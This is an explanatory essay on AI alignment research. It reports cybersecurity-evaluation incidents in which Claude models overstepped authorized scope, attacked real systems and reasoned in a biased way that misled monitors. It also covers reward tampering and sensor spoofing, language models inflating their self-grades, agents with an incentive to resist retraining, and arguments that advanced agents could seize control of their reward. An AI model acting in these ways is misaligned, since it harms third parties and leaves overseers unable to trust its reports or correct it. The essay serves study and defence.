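The experiments come close to testing what happens when the objective is reversed. A model trained to prefer safe options argued its way to them when the principles called for risk, and a model trained to prefer risk did the opposite. An accidental flaw in the original model wouldn't explain both results.

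A larger language model graded the reasoning from 1, fully genuine, to 5, fully motivated. One of the researchers independently graded 50 examples, and 46 of those grades were within one point of the larger model's. But in the main prompt, Howe and Carroll asked the tested model what it thought the right answer was before it worked through the principles, which invites justification after the fact. When they told it to follow the principles directly, it complied more often, and motivated reasoning increased less smoothly. They tested one base model, ran each experiment once, and trained only on examples that conflicted with the later principles.

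The experiments therefore show that rewarding a model for its conclusions can slant its written reasoning. Any claim that the training also changed the model's underlying expectations is an inference, because motivated reasoning can either accurately record how the model reached its answer or justify an answer it had already settled on.

### Evidence that Claude models discounted

In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models, disclosed incidents in which a similar question arose outside a planned experiment. During cybersecurity tests, the models' instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected the models to the internet, and they acted against real systems.

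Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) attributed the incidents mainly to the faulty set-up. It said the false instructions had led the models to believe, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) revised this view, concluding that the models' reasoning was biased and that the company had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

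The main evidence comes from two models, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Anthropic took the evidence each had encountered and showed it, one piece at a time, to separate copies of the same model.

| Model | Evidence judged real during the task | Same evidence judged real in isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1% | 79% |
| Internal research model | 31% | 66% |

The two columns measure slightly different things. The separate copies had to answer a direct question, whereas the task figures count the models' unprompted remarks. Mythos 5 described 72% of its evidence as simulated and didn't label the other 27% as real or simulated. The internal model's figures cover only the period when it was testing whether its surroundings were real.

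In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the exercise included the company as a permitted target.

### A belief bent by the task, or trust in a false statement

The separate copies also received the evidence without the earlier context, which included the false statement. The gap in the table could therefore come from the task, the statement, or both.

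A model that trusts the statement would be justified in some scepticism about signs that it is on the real internet. Suppose it initially gives the statement a 1 in 10,000 chance of being false, and each new observation is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After 10 independent observations, the odds still favour a simulation by about 10 to 1. After 20, they favour the real internet by about 100 to 1. But test designers do build realistic environments, and a good replica of the internet would reproduce most of the same signs, so many observations might provide little more evidence than one. Anthropic also notes that many of its training environments are simulated, which may bias its models towards concluding that they are in a simulation when they are uncertain.

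Trust in the false statement doesn't easily explain, on its own, how Mythos 5's answers changed. The statement was there from the start and signs that the setting was real accumulated, so the model should have become more willing to admit that its actions might have real effects. Anthropic tested this by pausing the record at many points and asking the model. The admission rate peaked at about 88% shortly after the model committed to its plan, fell to about 15% within 200 actions, and was close to zero for a long stretch. The model was also more likely to admit possible harm when the question was described as private (27% compared with 13%).

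Mythos 5's beliefs may have mattered less than either reading implies. At one decision point, adding evidence that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model said it was or might be real from 11% to 88%. The model went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without that evidence. An unambiguous statement that the system was real stopped the original plan every time, but in 22% of replays the model then looked for a simulated way to carry it out. Anthropic treats this persistence as recklessness, a separate fault from biased reasoning.

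The evidence of pressure from the task is more direct for the internal research model. Its assigned target had shut down, so it couldn't complete its task. When the researchers added an option to give up without penalty and replayed the run from the point where the model discovered the shutdown, it gave up within four turns every time. When they showed it only unambiguous evidence that its surroundings were real, it left the real systems alone but always began looking for other targets that might be simulated. This search suggests that the unfinished task influenced what the model looked for, though its giving up doesn't show what it believed.

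The false statement probably explains why the models first assumed they were in a simulation, and the task or their own earlier actions probably helped sustain that assumption. Earlier actions did have an effect. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came right before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. A more decisive experiment would give separate copies the same evidence and the false statement, but no task. If they still judged most of the evidence real, the statement alone couldn't explain the gap.

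Anthropic found no single cause in training. Milder biased reasoning fell from 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early in reinforcement learning to 2.0% late in it, so the training didn't seem to reward it directly. Howe and Carroll measured a steady rise, but they had deliberately trained their model towards the conflicting behaviour. Adding more tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, including impossible ones that reward only stopping, reduced the bias. The average score fell from 5.2 to 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased. The released version of Mythos 5 scored 4.1. These are Anthropic's own findings, and it also engaged METR, an independent evaluation organization, to investigate.

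Biased reasoning can also mislead whoever checks it. In Howe and Carroll's experiments, a small monitoring model correctly rejected some answers when it saw them alone, but approved them after reading the reasoning. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't. But hiding the reasoning isn't always safer. The same monitor would probably have missed the internal model's incident if that model hadn't noticed the harm and described it in writing.

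## Reward tampering and objectives defined on beliefs

An agent can also raise its score by interfering with whatever produces it, which researchers call reward tampering. One form, sensor tampering, corrupts the information the reward function receives. For example, a robot arm rewarded whenever its camera shows a cup on the shelf could hold a photograph of that scene in front of the lens.

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), used a hypothetical device called the delusion box to describe the general problem. The box sits between the environment and the agent and can change each observation before the agent receives it. At every step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box to run. At first the box passes observations through unchanged.

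They considered four idealized agents with unlimited computing power, which differ mainly in what they maximize.

| Agent | What it maximizes | Uses the box? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward contained in its observations | Yes | The box can set every reward to the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Early achievement of a goal defined on its observations | Yes | The box can produce the shortest series of observations that meets the goal |
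| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes | The box can produce a predictable series |
| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about its environment | Not consistently | The box hides the part of the environment it has most to learn from |

For the reward-seeking agent, let P be the probability it gives to the box existing, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using the box, where the maximum is 1. Trying to use the box is worth at least P. Ignoring it is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), so the agent will use the box once

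$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

The agent switches by the time it is 67% sure that the box exists if r̄ is 0.5, or 91% sure if r̄ is 0.9. Exploration can make the agent as sure as it needs to be, so a more rewarding task only delays the switch.

In the video game NetHack, an agent found something close to a delusion box. *Motif* (2023) describes a task where the agent must find a character called the Oracle deep in a dungeon. The success test checks whether a character that looks like the Oracle is next to the agent. The agent passed about 30% of the time but almost never left the first level. It waited for a particular monster, killed it and ate the corpse, which causes hallucinations that make monsters look like other characters. It then stayed near another monster without attacking until that monster looked like the Oracle.

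An agent trained only on the game's own reward didn't discover the trick. The successful agent also received a reward learned from a language model's preferences, which helped it survive the thousands of turns the trick required. The researchers also tried not counting successes during hallucinations, so that the test depended on the agent's actual condition as well as on what the screen showed. The agent still completed the task, though less often.

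### Computing the score from the model's states

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed a similar change for agents that learn their own models. The agent first infers the most probable model q of its environment from its history h of actions and observations. It then computes its utility from the model's internal states z:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\; u_q(h,z)$$

This averages the utility of the possible states, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If the arm's model assigns a 70% probability to the cup being on the shelf, and that outcome is worth 1 and all others 0, the utility is 0.7. Placing a photograph in front of the lens doesn't change this number if the model identifies it as a photograph.

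Hibbard's simpler example is a guessing game. The environment contains a variable s that is set at random to true or false every four steps. At each step the agent guesses the next value of s and earns 1 if it is right. The agent normally observes s, but it can turn on a delusion box and choose what it observes instead.

With the box off, the agent can be certain of three guesses out of four and has an even chance on the other, so its average utility is

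$$\frac{3 \times 1 + 0.5}{4} = 0.875$$

With the box on, the agent can't see the new values, and its average falls to 0.5. If the utility depended on the guess matching the observation instead of s, the agent could make every observation match its guess and score 1 each time. The box therefore adds 0.125 per step for an agent scored on its observations and subtracts 0.375 for one scored on its model.

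This works only if the model separates s from the observation. The agent can learn the difference during an initial training period by turning the box on for a step or two and then off again. The observation returns to its earlier value, so something other than the observation must have stored that value. The objective must also refer to the right variable in the learned model, which is a separate problem.

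The agent avoids the box because it needs information. Hibbard points out that in a deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model can predict everything without observing it. In the guessing game, such an agent would earn 1 with the box on or off, so it would be indifferent between using the box and avoiding it.

Hibbard offers examples but no general proof, and in a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), he concedes that the agent needs an accurate model. Someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair. Hibbard treats such failures as simpler than tampering and likely in any agent with an inaccurate model. But with a model-based utility, model errors can also distort how the agent evaluates outcomes. If the arm wrongly believes that a cup is on the shelf, it may act badly, and it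 also counts the cup as a success.

Hibbard proved that an agent of this kind won't replace its utility function, because it judges the replacement by the function it already has. The proof assumes that the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement and that the environment can't read or alter the agent's program. The proof doesn't cover the model in the same way, because the agent learns the model from past experience and doesn't choose it for its future results. This leaves open what happens when the agent's actions can influence how its model changes.

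### Tracing incentives with a diagram

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) studies this using causal influence diagrams. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means that one thing may influence another, and a dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

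An agent can have an incentive to influence something as a means to reward only if a chain of arrows, solid or dotted, runs from a decision, through that thing, to a reward. Even then there may be no incentive, because an arrow allows an influence without guaranteeing it. The diagrams can therefore rule incentives out but can't prove that they exist. *MONA* (2025) uses the same test to compare its short-sighted agents with ordinary ones, which can have an incentive to control every later state and reward.

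Everitt and colleagues apply the method to a small grid in which an agent should push diamonds, not rocks, into a goal area. The agent's camera shows four squares at a time, and the reward function counts the diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. The agent can step on a special tile to add a fake diamond to one of the four squares in the camera's image. The fakes move with the camera, and trying to add a fifth removes them all. The agent gets the highest reward by adding four fake diamonds and walking to the goal area.

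Claim 6 is that a standard agent may have an incentive to tamper in this way, because its action affects the camera, and through it the observation and the reward. The incentive is weaker if the agent also needs the camera to navigate, since the fakes block its own view. Giving the reward function a separate camera removes this drawback and can strengthen the incentive.

According to Claim 7, a reward function that depends on the agent's whole history can avoid the problem if some deterministic policy reliably does the task. The function does this by rewarding the agent only while its actions match that policy. In the grid, it would reward the agent only if it steps up, steps right and then stops. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that this is rarely useful, because a designer who knows the right policy could program it directly.

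Claims 8 and 9 concern Hibbard's approach, which Everitt and colleagues call belief-based reward. The reward function takes the agent's belief state as input, so observations affect reward only by changing that state. In the grid, the camera is clear at the start, so the agent can learn where the real diamonds are. Training a model to predict future observations favors tracking the real diamonds even when fakes cover the view, because the fakes can come off later. If the reward function uses the tracked positions, the agent gains no reward by taping on fake diamonds.

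### When the agent can influence its own model

A belief state is a set of numbers whose meaning depends on the model that produced it. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, one predictive model represents 90% confidence in state 1 over state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), while another represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first model would encourage the opposite behaviour if used with the second.

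Suppose state 1 means the cup is on the shelf, and the reward equals the first number. With the current model, placing the cup on the shelf leads to (0.9, 0.1) and leaving it on the table leads to (0.1, 0.9). Engineers plan to retrain the model tonight, which will swap the two numbers in each pair. The arm can let them do this or block the retraining, which reduces its reward by 0.2. Tomorrow it will choose whether to place the cup on the shelf.

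The arm judges both options with its current model, but the result depends on which model it assumes will choose tomorrow's action.

| Option | Score if the arm foresees the change | Score if the arm ignores the change |
|---|---|---|
| Allow retraining | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Block retraining | 0.7 | 0.7 |

An arm that foresees the change predicts that the retrained model will make it leave the cup on the table. That outcome is worth only 0.1 by its current standard, so the arm blocks the retraining. This is an example of Claim 8, which says that an agent that takes such changes into account may have an incentive to preserve its predictive model. The agent could also protect its objective by having the reward function updated to match the new model.

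If an arm ignores the change, it plans as if it will still use the current model tomorrow. It expects to place the cup whether or not it blocks the retraining, so it would only lose 0.2 by blocking it. According to Claim 9, such an agent has no incentive to influence its predictive model.

The incentive to preserve the current model can also protect an ordinary mistake. Suppose the model predicts with certainty that a cup released half over the edge will stay put, and retraining would teach the arm to place cups more slowly and carefully. According to the current model, the change would only lose time, so an arm that foresees the retraining has a reason to resist the correction.

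Ignoring the change removes that resistance but doesn't make the new score right. After the retraining shown in the table, the reward function misreads the swapped numbers, so the arm leaves the cup on the table. The engineers would have to update the reward function along with the model.

Trained networks encode the same information in incompatible ways. In *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*, Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) took agents that drive a simulated car from images and split each into an encoder, which turns images into numbers, and a controller, which turns the numbers into actions. When they joined an encoder to a controller from another agent, trained on the same task from a different random start, the score averaged 175. Intact agents averaged 829 on the same driving task in *R3L* (2024).

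After Ricciardi and colleagues fitted a simple mapping between the two encodings, the combined agents averaged 822. The encoder had therefore supplied the necessary information, but in a form the controller couldn't use directly. The mapping worked much worse in a lunar landing task, where small mismatches may cause a crash. The networks were trained separately, and retraining a single network may change its encoding less.

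### How the conditions can fail

Claims 8 and 9 assume that the reward function is fixed and the predictive model is private, meaning that the model and its beliefs affect the environment only through the agent's actions. Belief-based rewards prevent sensor tampering only if the reward function also interprets the beliefs correctly.

DreamerV3 doesn't meet the first condition. Its reward head reads the model state, much as a belief-based reward would, but it keeps training on the rewards the agent receives. If an arm with this design held up the photograph and received a reward, the head would learn to predict a reward for holding up photographs. Even if the model represented the trick perfectly, the trick would still count as a success under the objective.

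This may not happen until the agent has tried the trick. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, a forum post on agents that learn their reward models, argues that whatever first predicts the rewards well tends to keep its value, because no prediction errors remain to change it. An arm that has learned to value cups on shelves would then have no particular reason to experiment with photographs. The post also warns that an agent might sabotage the training of its reward model if it understood how that training works.

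Designers who need to correct the reward function can have the agent score all imagined futures with the current function. The agent then ignores later changes to that function, just as it ignores changes to its model. Everitt and Hutter (2016) instead have the agent treat rewards as evidence about what it should value. They constrain its actions using its own beliefs, so the designer doesn't have to list every action that counts as tampering.

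An audit can break the privacy condition. Suppose engineers inspect the arm's model every night and shut the arm down if the model predicts too many broken cups. The model now affects the environment through the engineers, so the arm's actions can affect how many cups it will place by changing its model. Claim 9 therefore no longer rules out an incentive to alter the model.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) raises a similar concern about language models that grade their own work. The models inflated their grades when the grades determined their reward. Separating the grades from the reward reduced the inflation, though some overconfidence could remain. The paper cautions that a model aware of its situation might still inflate its grades to influence decisions about its deployment.

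The third condition can fail even if the reward function reads every number correctly, because the agent can influence what it finds out. Suppose the arm has just released a cup and gives it a 60% chance of being on the shelf. Looking would settle the question. The arm's expected reward depends on how the reward function treats uncertainty:

| Reward function | Without looking | After looking, on average |
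|---|---|---|
| Pays 1 if the belief is above 50% | 1 | 0.6 |
| Pays the probability itself | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Pays 1 if the belief is above 95% | 0 | 0.6 |

The first function rewards the arm for looking away, which requires no change to its camera or its model. Everitt and colleagues suggest giving reward only when it is clear that the agent has completed the task, as the last function does. This works if the model's confidence is justified. Suppose the arm releases a cup half over the edge, and the model assigns a 99% probability to the cup staying put. The arm then gets its reward without looking, even though the cup falls.

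The observations must also be able to reveal whether the task is done. If the arm always turns its camera away before cups fall, its beliefs may never include the falls, and then a reward function computed from those beliefs can't penalize the falls.

### Using current values to vet new experience

Everitt and colleagues left practical tests of these designs to future work. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) tests a related idea, in which an agent uses its current values to decide which experiences to learn from.

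The agent has a reward model R and an estimate Q of the reward still to come. Both start from a set of experiences that contain no tampering. When the agent takes a new step in the environment, it does the following:

1. Compare the reward it received with the reward model's prediction. If they are close, accept the experience.
2. Otherwise, train two temporary copies of the agent for the same number of updates, one with the new experience and one without it.
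3. Run both resulting policies through a model of the environment for n steps and score them with the current R and Q, in the same way that TD-MPC2 scores its plans.
4. Accept the experience if including it doesn't lower the score. If it does, discard the experience and reset the environment.

In one test, the agent is supposed to move a box up, but a tile at the bottom of the grid gives a false reward of 5, and collecting it repeatedly moves the box down. The agent first learned in a version without the false reward. When it later found the tile, a copy of the agent trained on that experience shifted towards collecting the false reward. The agent's current estimates scored this below moving the box up, so the agent rejected the experience.

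The check depends on training the copies for long enough. When Opryshko and colleagues compared the policy before and after a single update, the check didn't reliably prevent tampering, because the agent's estimates already favoured the new behaviour by the time the policy changed.

In tests on four grid tasks and three simulated robots, the method always reached about the same true performance as an agent trained on the true reward, while ordinary agents learned to exploit the false one. The checks made training on the robots 1.8 to 4.2 times slower.

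Grid tasks of this kind are still a problem for much more capable systems. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) adapted several of these tasks for language models. The models earned high observed rewards but did worse on the hidden safety objectives, and training them on the observed reward widened the gap.

### When the current estimate is wrong

Opryshko and colleagues prove that if the score is always within ε of a policy's true value, the agent rejects any experience that would lower the true value by more than 2ε. The bound is 2ε because the errors in the two copies' scores can add up.

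When the agent scores policies with the true dynamics and enough rollouts, the error is at most

$$\varepsilon = \frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon_R + \gamma^n \varepsilon_Q$$

where ε_R and ε_Q are the largest errors in R and Q. With γ = 0.95 and n = 30, the settings for most of the grid tasks, this is about 15.7ε_R + 0.21ε_Q. If the reward model is off by up to 0.05 and Q by up to 1, then ε is about 1, and a single accepted experience could lower the true value by up to 2. The guarantee applies to one decision at a time, so it doesn't limit the total loss from many.

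The check does not protect against errors already in the agent's reward model. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent learned to collect boosts repeatedly instead of following the course. If the reward model already rewards collecting boosts, experiences that lead the agent to collect more of them raise the score, and the agent accepts them.

The paper also warns that a poor initial estimate can entrench bad preferences. The acceptance rule suggests how this could happen. Suppose the arm's models wrongly predict that a cup released half over the edge will stay put and earn a reward. The arm releases a cup this way, the cup falls, and no reward arrives, which triggers a check. The copy that learns from the fall starts placing cups more slowly. The current models give this copy a lower score because they still predict that the quick release works, so the arm discards the evidence that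 would have corrected them. The arm can fail to distinguish a correction from corruption because both lead to behaviour that its current models score lower.

Unfamiliar surroundings can also make the estimate unreliable. In one grid task, the agent should behave the same whether or not a supervisor is present. Increasing the number of supervisors from one to ten changed only what the agent saw, but the reward model's predictions became much less accurate and the agent detected harmful experiences less consistently.

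Much of the method's success may come from the clean data it starts with. When Opryshko and colleagues removed the check and froze the reward model after initial training, the agent still matched the one trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. In the supervisor task, however, performance collapsed without the check. In one run with a simulated four-legged robot, the policy exploited errors in the frozen reward model, and its predicted return rose far above any achievable return while its true performance collapsed.

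In the task most like the delusion box, the agent waters tomatoes, and a bucket in the grid makes every square look like a watered tomato. The method prevented the agent from exploiting the bucket only when the researchers supplied a model of the environment that tracked the real tomatoes. In most of the other tasks, they scored policies with the true dynamics. They tested a learned model only in the box-moving task, where it worked as well as the real environment.

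## Which part of the model the objective should read

A model that tracks the real tomatoes helps the tomato-watering agent only if the objective reads the part of the model that represents them. An accurate world model usually represents both the state of the world and what the sensors will show, because predicting the second requires the first. The robot arm's model might have one variable for whether the cup is on the shelf and another for whether the camera shows a cup on the shelf. In ordinary work the two variables always agree.

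| Situation | Cup on the shelf | Camera shows a cup on the shelf |
|---|---|---|
| The arm places the cup properly | Yes | Yes |
| The arm leaves the cup on the table | No | No |
| The arm drops the cup | No | No |
| The arm holds a photograph in front of the lens | No | Yes |

Suppose engineers train a reward head on the first three situations. Let s be 1 if the cup is on the shelf and c be 1 if the camera shows it there, with both 0 otherwise. The head could compute

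$$r = w\,s + (1-w)\,c$$

Since s and c are equal in all the training data, every value of w fits perfectly. The photograph's score, 1 − w, could therefore be anything from 0 to 1, and more data of the same kind won't narrow that range.

The value of w can depend on incidental details of the network. Suppose the model encodes c on twice the scale of s, and a linear reward head starts with zero weights and learns by gradient descent. The head also gives c twice the weight, so c contributes four times as much to the score as s. Then w is 0.2, and the photograph scores 0.8.

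One training example of the photograph with a reward of 0 would force w to be 1. But someone has to know that the cup isn't there to assign that reward, and training on a crude photograph may not generalize to a trick that nobody recognizes.

### Past rewards fit two models

An agent that learns its goal from the rewards it receives has a harder problem, because the photograph would earn it a reward of 1. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that such an agent can never separate the message from what it is about.

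In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen uses an imaginary box to explain the problem. The box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the display, software reads the number, and the agent receives it as a reward. The agent's past rewards fit two models equally well: a world-state model, in which the reward is the number on the box, and a signal model, in which the reward is the number the camera records.

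The agent could test the two models by putting a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.6, the world-state model predicts a reward of 0.6 and the signal model predicts 1. The agent receives 1, as the signal model predicted. No result could have counted against the signal model, because the agent learns about its reward only through the signal.

The test is attractive even to an agent that strongly favours the world-state model. Suppose the agent has 1,000 steps left and testing the card costs it one step's work, worth 0.6. If the signal model is right, leaving the card in place gains 0.4 per step, or 400 in total. With p as the probability of the signal model, the test is worthwhile if

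$$400\,p > 0.6\,(1-p)$$

which holds for any p above about 0.15%.

The argument relies on these assumptions:

1. The agent can come up with both models.
2. It understands the value of finding out which is right, and acts accordingly.
3. It has no overwhelming initial bias against the signal model.
4. The test is cheap according to both models.
5. Some course of action open to the agent would give it control of the signal.
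6. The agent can carry out that plan even if people try to stop it.

In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. That conclusion depends on all six assumptions, and the last two are the hardest to judge in advance. If the camera is unguarded, for example, an agent could put a card in front of it without having to outwit anyone.

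Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* points out that the fifth assumption fails for simple systems with a restricted set of actions, although internet access would give them many more. Another reply, also discussed in the interview, is that training an agent with reward doesn't necessarily make it pursue reward, as with the arm that learned to value cups on shelves. This reply works better for a policy shaped by past rewards than for a planner that compares plans by predicted reward, because the planner would choose the card as soon as its reward model gave that plan a high score.

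The third assumption can also be challenged, because a designer might build in a preference for the world-state model. The calculation above shows how strong that preference would have to be if the agent maximizes its average reward. A risk-averse agent needs a weaker preference, because it gives more weight to the possibility that the card achieves nothing.

Cohen and his co-authors discuss risk aversion and four other remedies, and have concerns about all of them. A myopic agent considers only near-term reward, so it gains little from a long effort to control the reward signal. An imitator copies human behaviour, and a quantilizer picks at random from the better actions that a trusted source, such as a person, might take. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from human behaviour instead of from a reward signal. Most of these remedies limit how hard the agent searches for reward,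 which also reduces some of the benefit of having a planner.

### Carrying an objective over to a new model

Designers could instead write the objective in terms of the model's variables, as in Hibbard's proposal. The objective then depends on the model keeping those variables. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent that replaces its ontology, the set of states and objects its model uses to describe the world. The original goal may have no definite meaning in the new ontology, in which case the agent can't plan towards it until its meaning is settled.

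This is a bigger change than the retraining that swapped two numbers in the arm's belief state, because a new model might track the positions of thousands of points on surfaces and have no variable for "cup" or "on".

De Blanc argues that agents need a well-defined procedure for such changes. One possibility is to score each new state by how the old model would have described it:

$$U_{\text{new}}(z) = \sum_s P(s \mid z)\,U_{\text{old}}(s)$$

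Here z is a state of the new model, s is a state of the old one, and P(s | z) is the probability that the old model would have represented z as s. Suppose the new model correctly predicts that a cup half over the edge will fall, but the old model would have represented the same scene as "on the shelf" with probability 0.9. If a cup on the shelf is worth 1 and any other outcome is worth 0, the translated objective still gives the scene a value of 0.9, so the arm's objective keeps the old model's mistake even though its dynamics are now accurate.

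John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* traces the difficulty to the people whose goals the agent should serve. People care about things in their own model of the world, many of which they never observe directly. Wentworth imagines an AI system that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. If one world contains a genocide that the pictures don't show, the person may rank it equal to a world without one, even though they strongly prefer the second.

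The AI system's model may have no variable that matches what the person cares about, or it may have one that nobody knows how to find. Showing that a suitable variable exists rules out only the first problem.

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) give conditions under which a concept is sure to carry over from one agent's model to another's. The two agents predict the same observations but explain them with different latent variables, which they infer rather than observe. Roughly, a latent variable carries over if it accounts for everything the separate observations have in common and can be inferred from any one of them. The theorems still apply when these conditions hold only approximately.

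A cup's position comes close to meeting these conditions when several cameras film the shelf. Each image shows where the cup is, and that position explains why the images agree. But if tampering makes every image identical to a genuine one, no variable inferred from the images can distinguish them from genuine ones. The designer would need an observation that the tampering doesn't affect, such as the weight on the shelf.

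### A reporter for what the model represents

Engineers who can't find the right variable by hand might train the system to report it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets this out as a research problem for the Alignment Research Center.

Their example is an AI system that operates a vault to protect a diamond. A predictor takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show. People judge some of the predicted videos, a model learns to predict their judgments, and a search looks for actions that this model would rate highly. Some of these action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One might replace the diamond with a fake or put a screen in front of the camera, and its predicted video would look perfect.

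The predictor needs to represent the fake or the screen in some form to predict that video correctly. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose adding a reporter, a second output computed from the predictor's internal state that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People train the reporter on cases simple enough that they can be sure of the answer.

At least two kinds of reporter would do well in that training. Let z be the predictor's internal state, v(z) the video it predicts, and h(v) the answer a person would give after watching the video. A direct translator computes

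$$t(z)$$

where t converts the predictor's representation into the human concept. If the predictor stores what is at each point in space, for example, t finds the point with the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault. A human simulator computes

$$h(v(z))$$

which discards everything the predictor represents except what a person would see.

| Situation | Person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
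|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is in place | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief puts up a screen that is obviously fake | No | No | No |
| A thief puts up a perfect fake | Yes | No | Yes |

Adding examples of tampering to the training data isn't enough if people can recognize all of it. The first three rows are suitable for training because people know the answers, but the reporters agree in all three. In the last row, the person's answer is wrong, so using it as a label would teach the reporter to miss the theft.

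Mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator. If people mislabel 10 of 1,000 examples in a predictable way, a simulator that reproduces their mistakes matches all 1,000 labels, while an accurate translator matches only 990.

### Attempts to favour the translator

Christiano and colleagues looked for a training method that would work no matter how the predictor represents the world. They proposed methods and tried to construct a case where each one would fail.

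"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" first tries to get better labels. A person could operate the vault, try to fool an observer, and then supply the true answer. This defeats a reporter that imitates the observer. But a reporter could apply ordinary human concepts more thoroughly than the observer did, such as by checking for all 100 software weaknesses a person might think of. That reporter would match the operator's answers in training and still miss an attack that relies on physics no human understands.

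AI assistants could extend human understanding, but gradient descent might discover useful regularities with less computation than any process that also explains them. People could instead adopt the best predictive model directly, but that model might have no variable for a diamond, which is the problem de Blanc described.

The other approach keeps the same labels and penalizes features that a human simulator is likely to have. The table gives the reasoning behind five penalties and the case in which each could fail.

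| What training penalizes | Why this might favour the translator | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning | Translating from a very large predictor could be more complex still |
| Computing time | The simulator has to work through that reasoning for every question | Human reasoning may be quick compared with reading a very large predictor |
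| Reliance on late stages of the prediction | The predictor can work out where the diamond is before it works out the whole video | It may work out what people will believe before it works out what is true |
| Compatibility with many predictors | The simulator needs only the video, which any predictor supplies | A simulator could recognize one predictor and give nonsense answers for the rest |
| Inconsistency across cases | The simulator treats each case separately | A simulator could learn to keep its answers consistent |

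The failure in the third row could happen if a thief tampers with the camera first and decides later whether to take the diamond. Once the thief controls the camera, people will certainly believe the diamond is safe. A reporter under pressure to answer early could base its answer on that belief, without working out whether the thief takes the diamond.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters for more varied answers, because a translator distinguishes situations that look the same to a person. A bad reporter could earn this reward by varying its answers at random.

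These counterexamples show only that a method could fail. A penalty on computing time might still work on the networks engineers build, and Christiano and colleagues thought it gave the translator a real advantage. Christiano put the chance that a solution exists for the worst case at perhaps 50%.

### A proof that correct feedback isn't enough

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) expressed the ambiguity as a theorem, using the causal influence diagrams from the work on reward tampering. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the value the agent considers most probable. In suitable environments, a sufficiently capable agent with enough information is truthful whenever it is honest, so rewarding correct answers looks promising.

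Their main result concerns an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method does not favor any of the agents that perform optimally in training, it may produce one that gives the answers the evaluator would approve. For example, an engineer might correctly label many pieces of code as working or faulty. A model that detects faults and a model that predicts the engineer's verdict would both score perfectly on that code, but they would give different answers for code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice.

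If the evaluator makes mistakes in training and the agent can learn the pattern in those mistakes, every agent that performs optimally under all changes to the environment will simulate the evaluator.

The first result rules out a guarantee but doesn't measure how often training goes wrong. It also assumes that the method doesn't favor some equally successful agents over others. A penalty on computing time does favor some, and feedback based on the network's internal state could too. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out the penalties that Christiano and colleagues studied. It also assumes that people and the agent use the same variables, so it doesn't address the change of ontology that defeated the last proposal for better labels.

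### Detecting tampering without labels for it

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built an experimental version of the vault. Each example is a short computer program in which a list represents the vault and initially contains a diamond. A protector takes one to four actions and a robber takes three to five. Three measurements then check the vault's contents: the brightest shine, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description mentions a diamond.

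In one example, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock. Changes to the program have already made the other two measurements positive whatever the vault contains. All three measurements are therefore positive, even though the diamond is gone.

The training data has a trusted part, where the measurements are always right, and an untrusted part, where they may be wrong. For the vault, the trusted part has 5,000 examples and the untrusted part has 20,000. In a tenth of the untrusted examples, all the measurements are positive but the diamond is missing. The detection methods are meant to turn a language model trained to predict the measurements into a detector of the real outcome, without using the true answers for untrusted examples.

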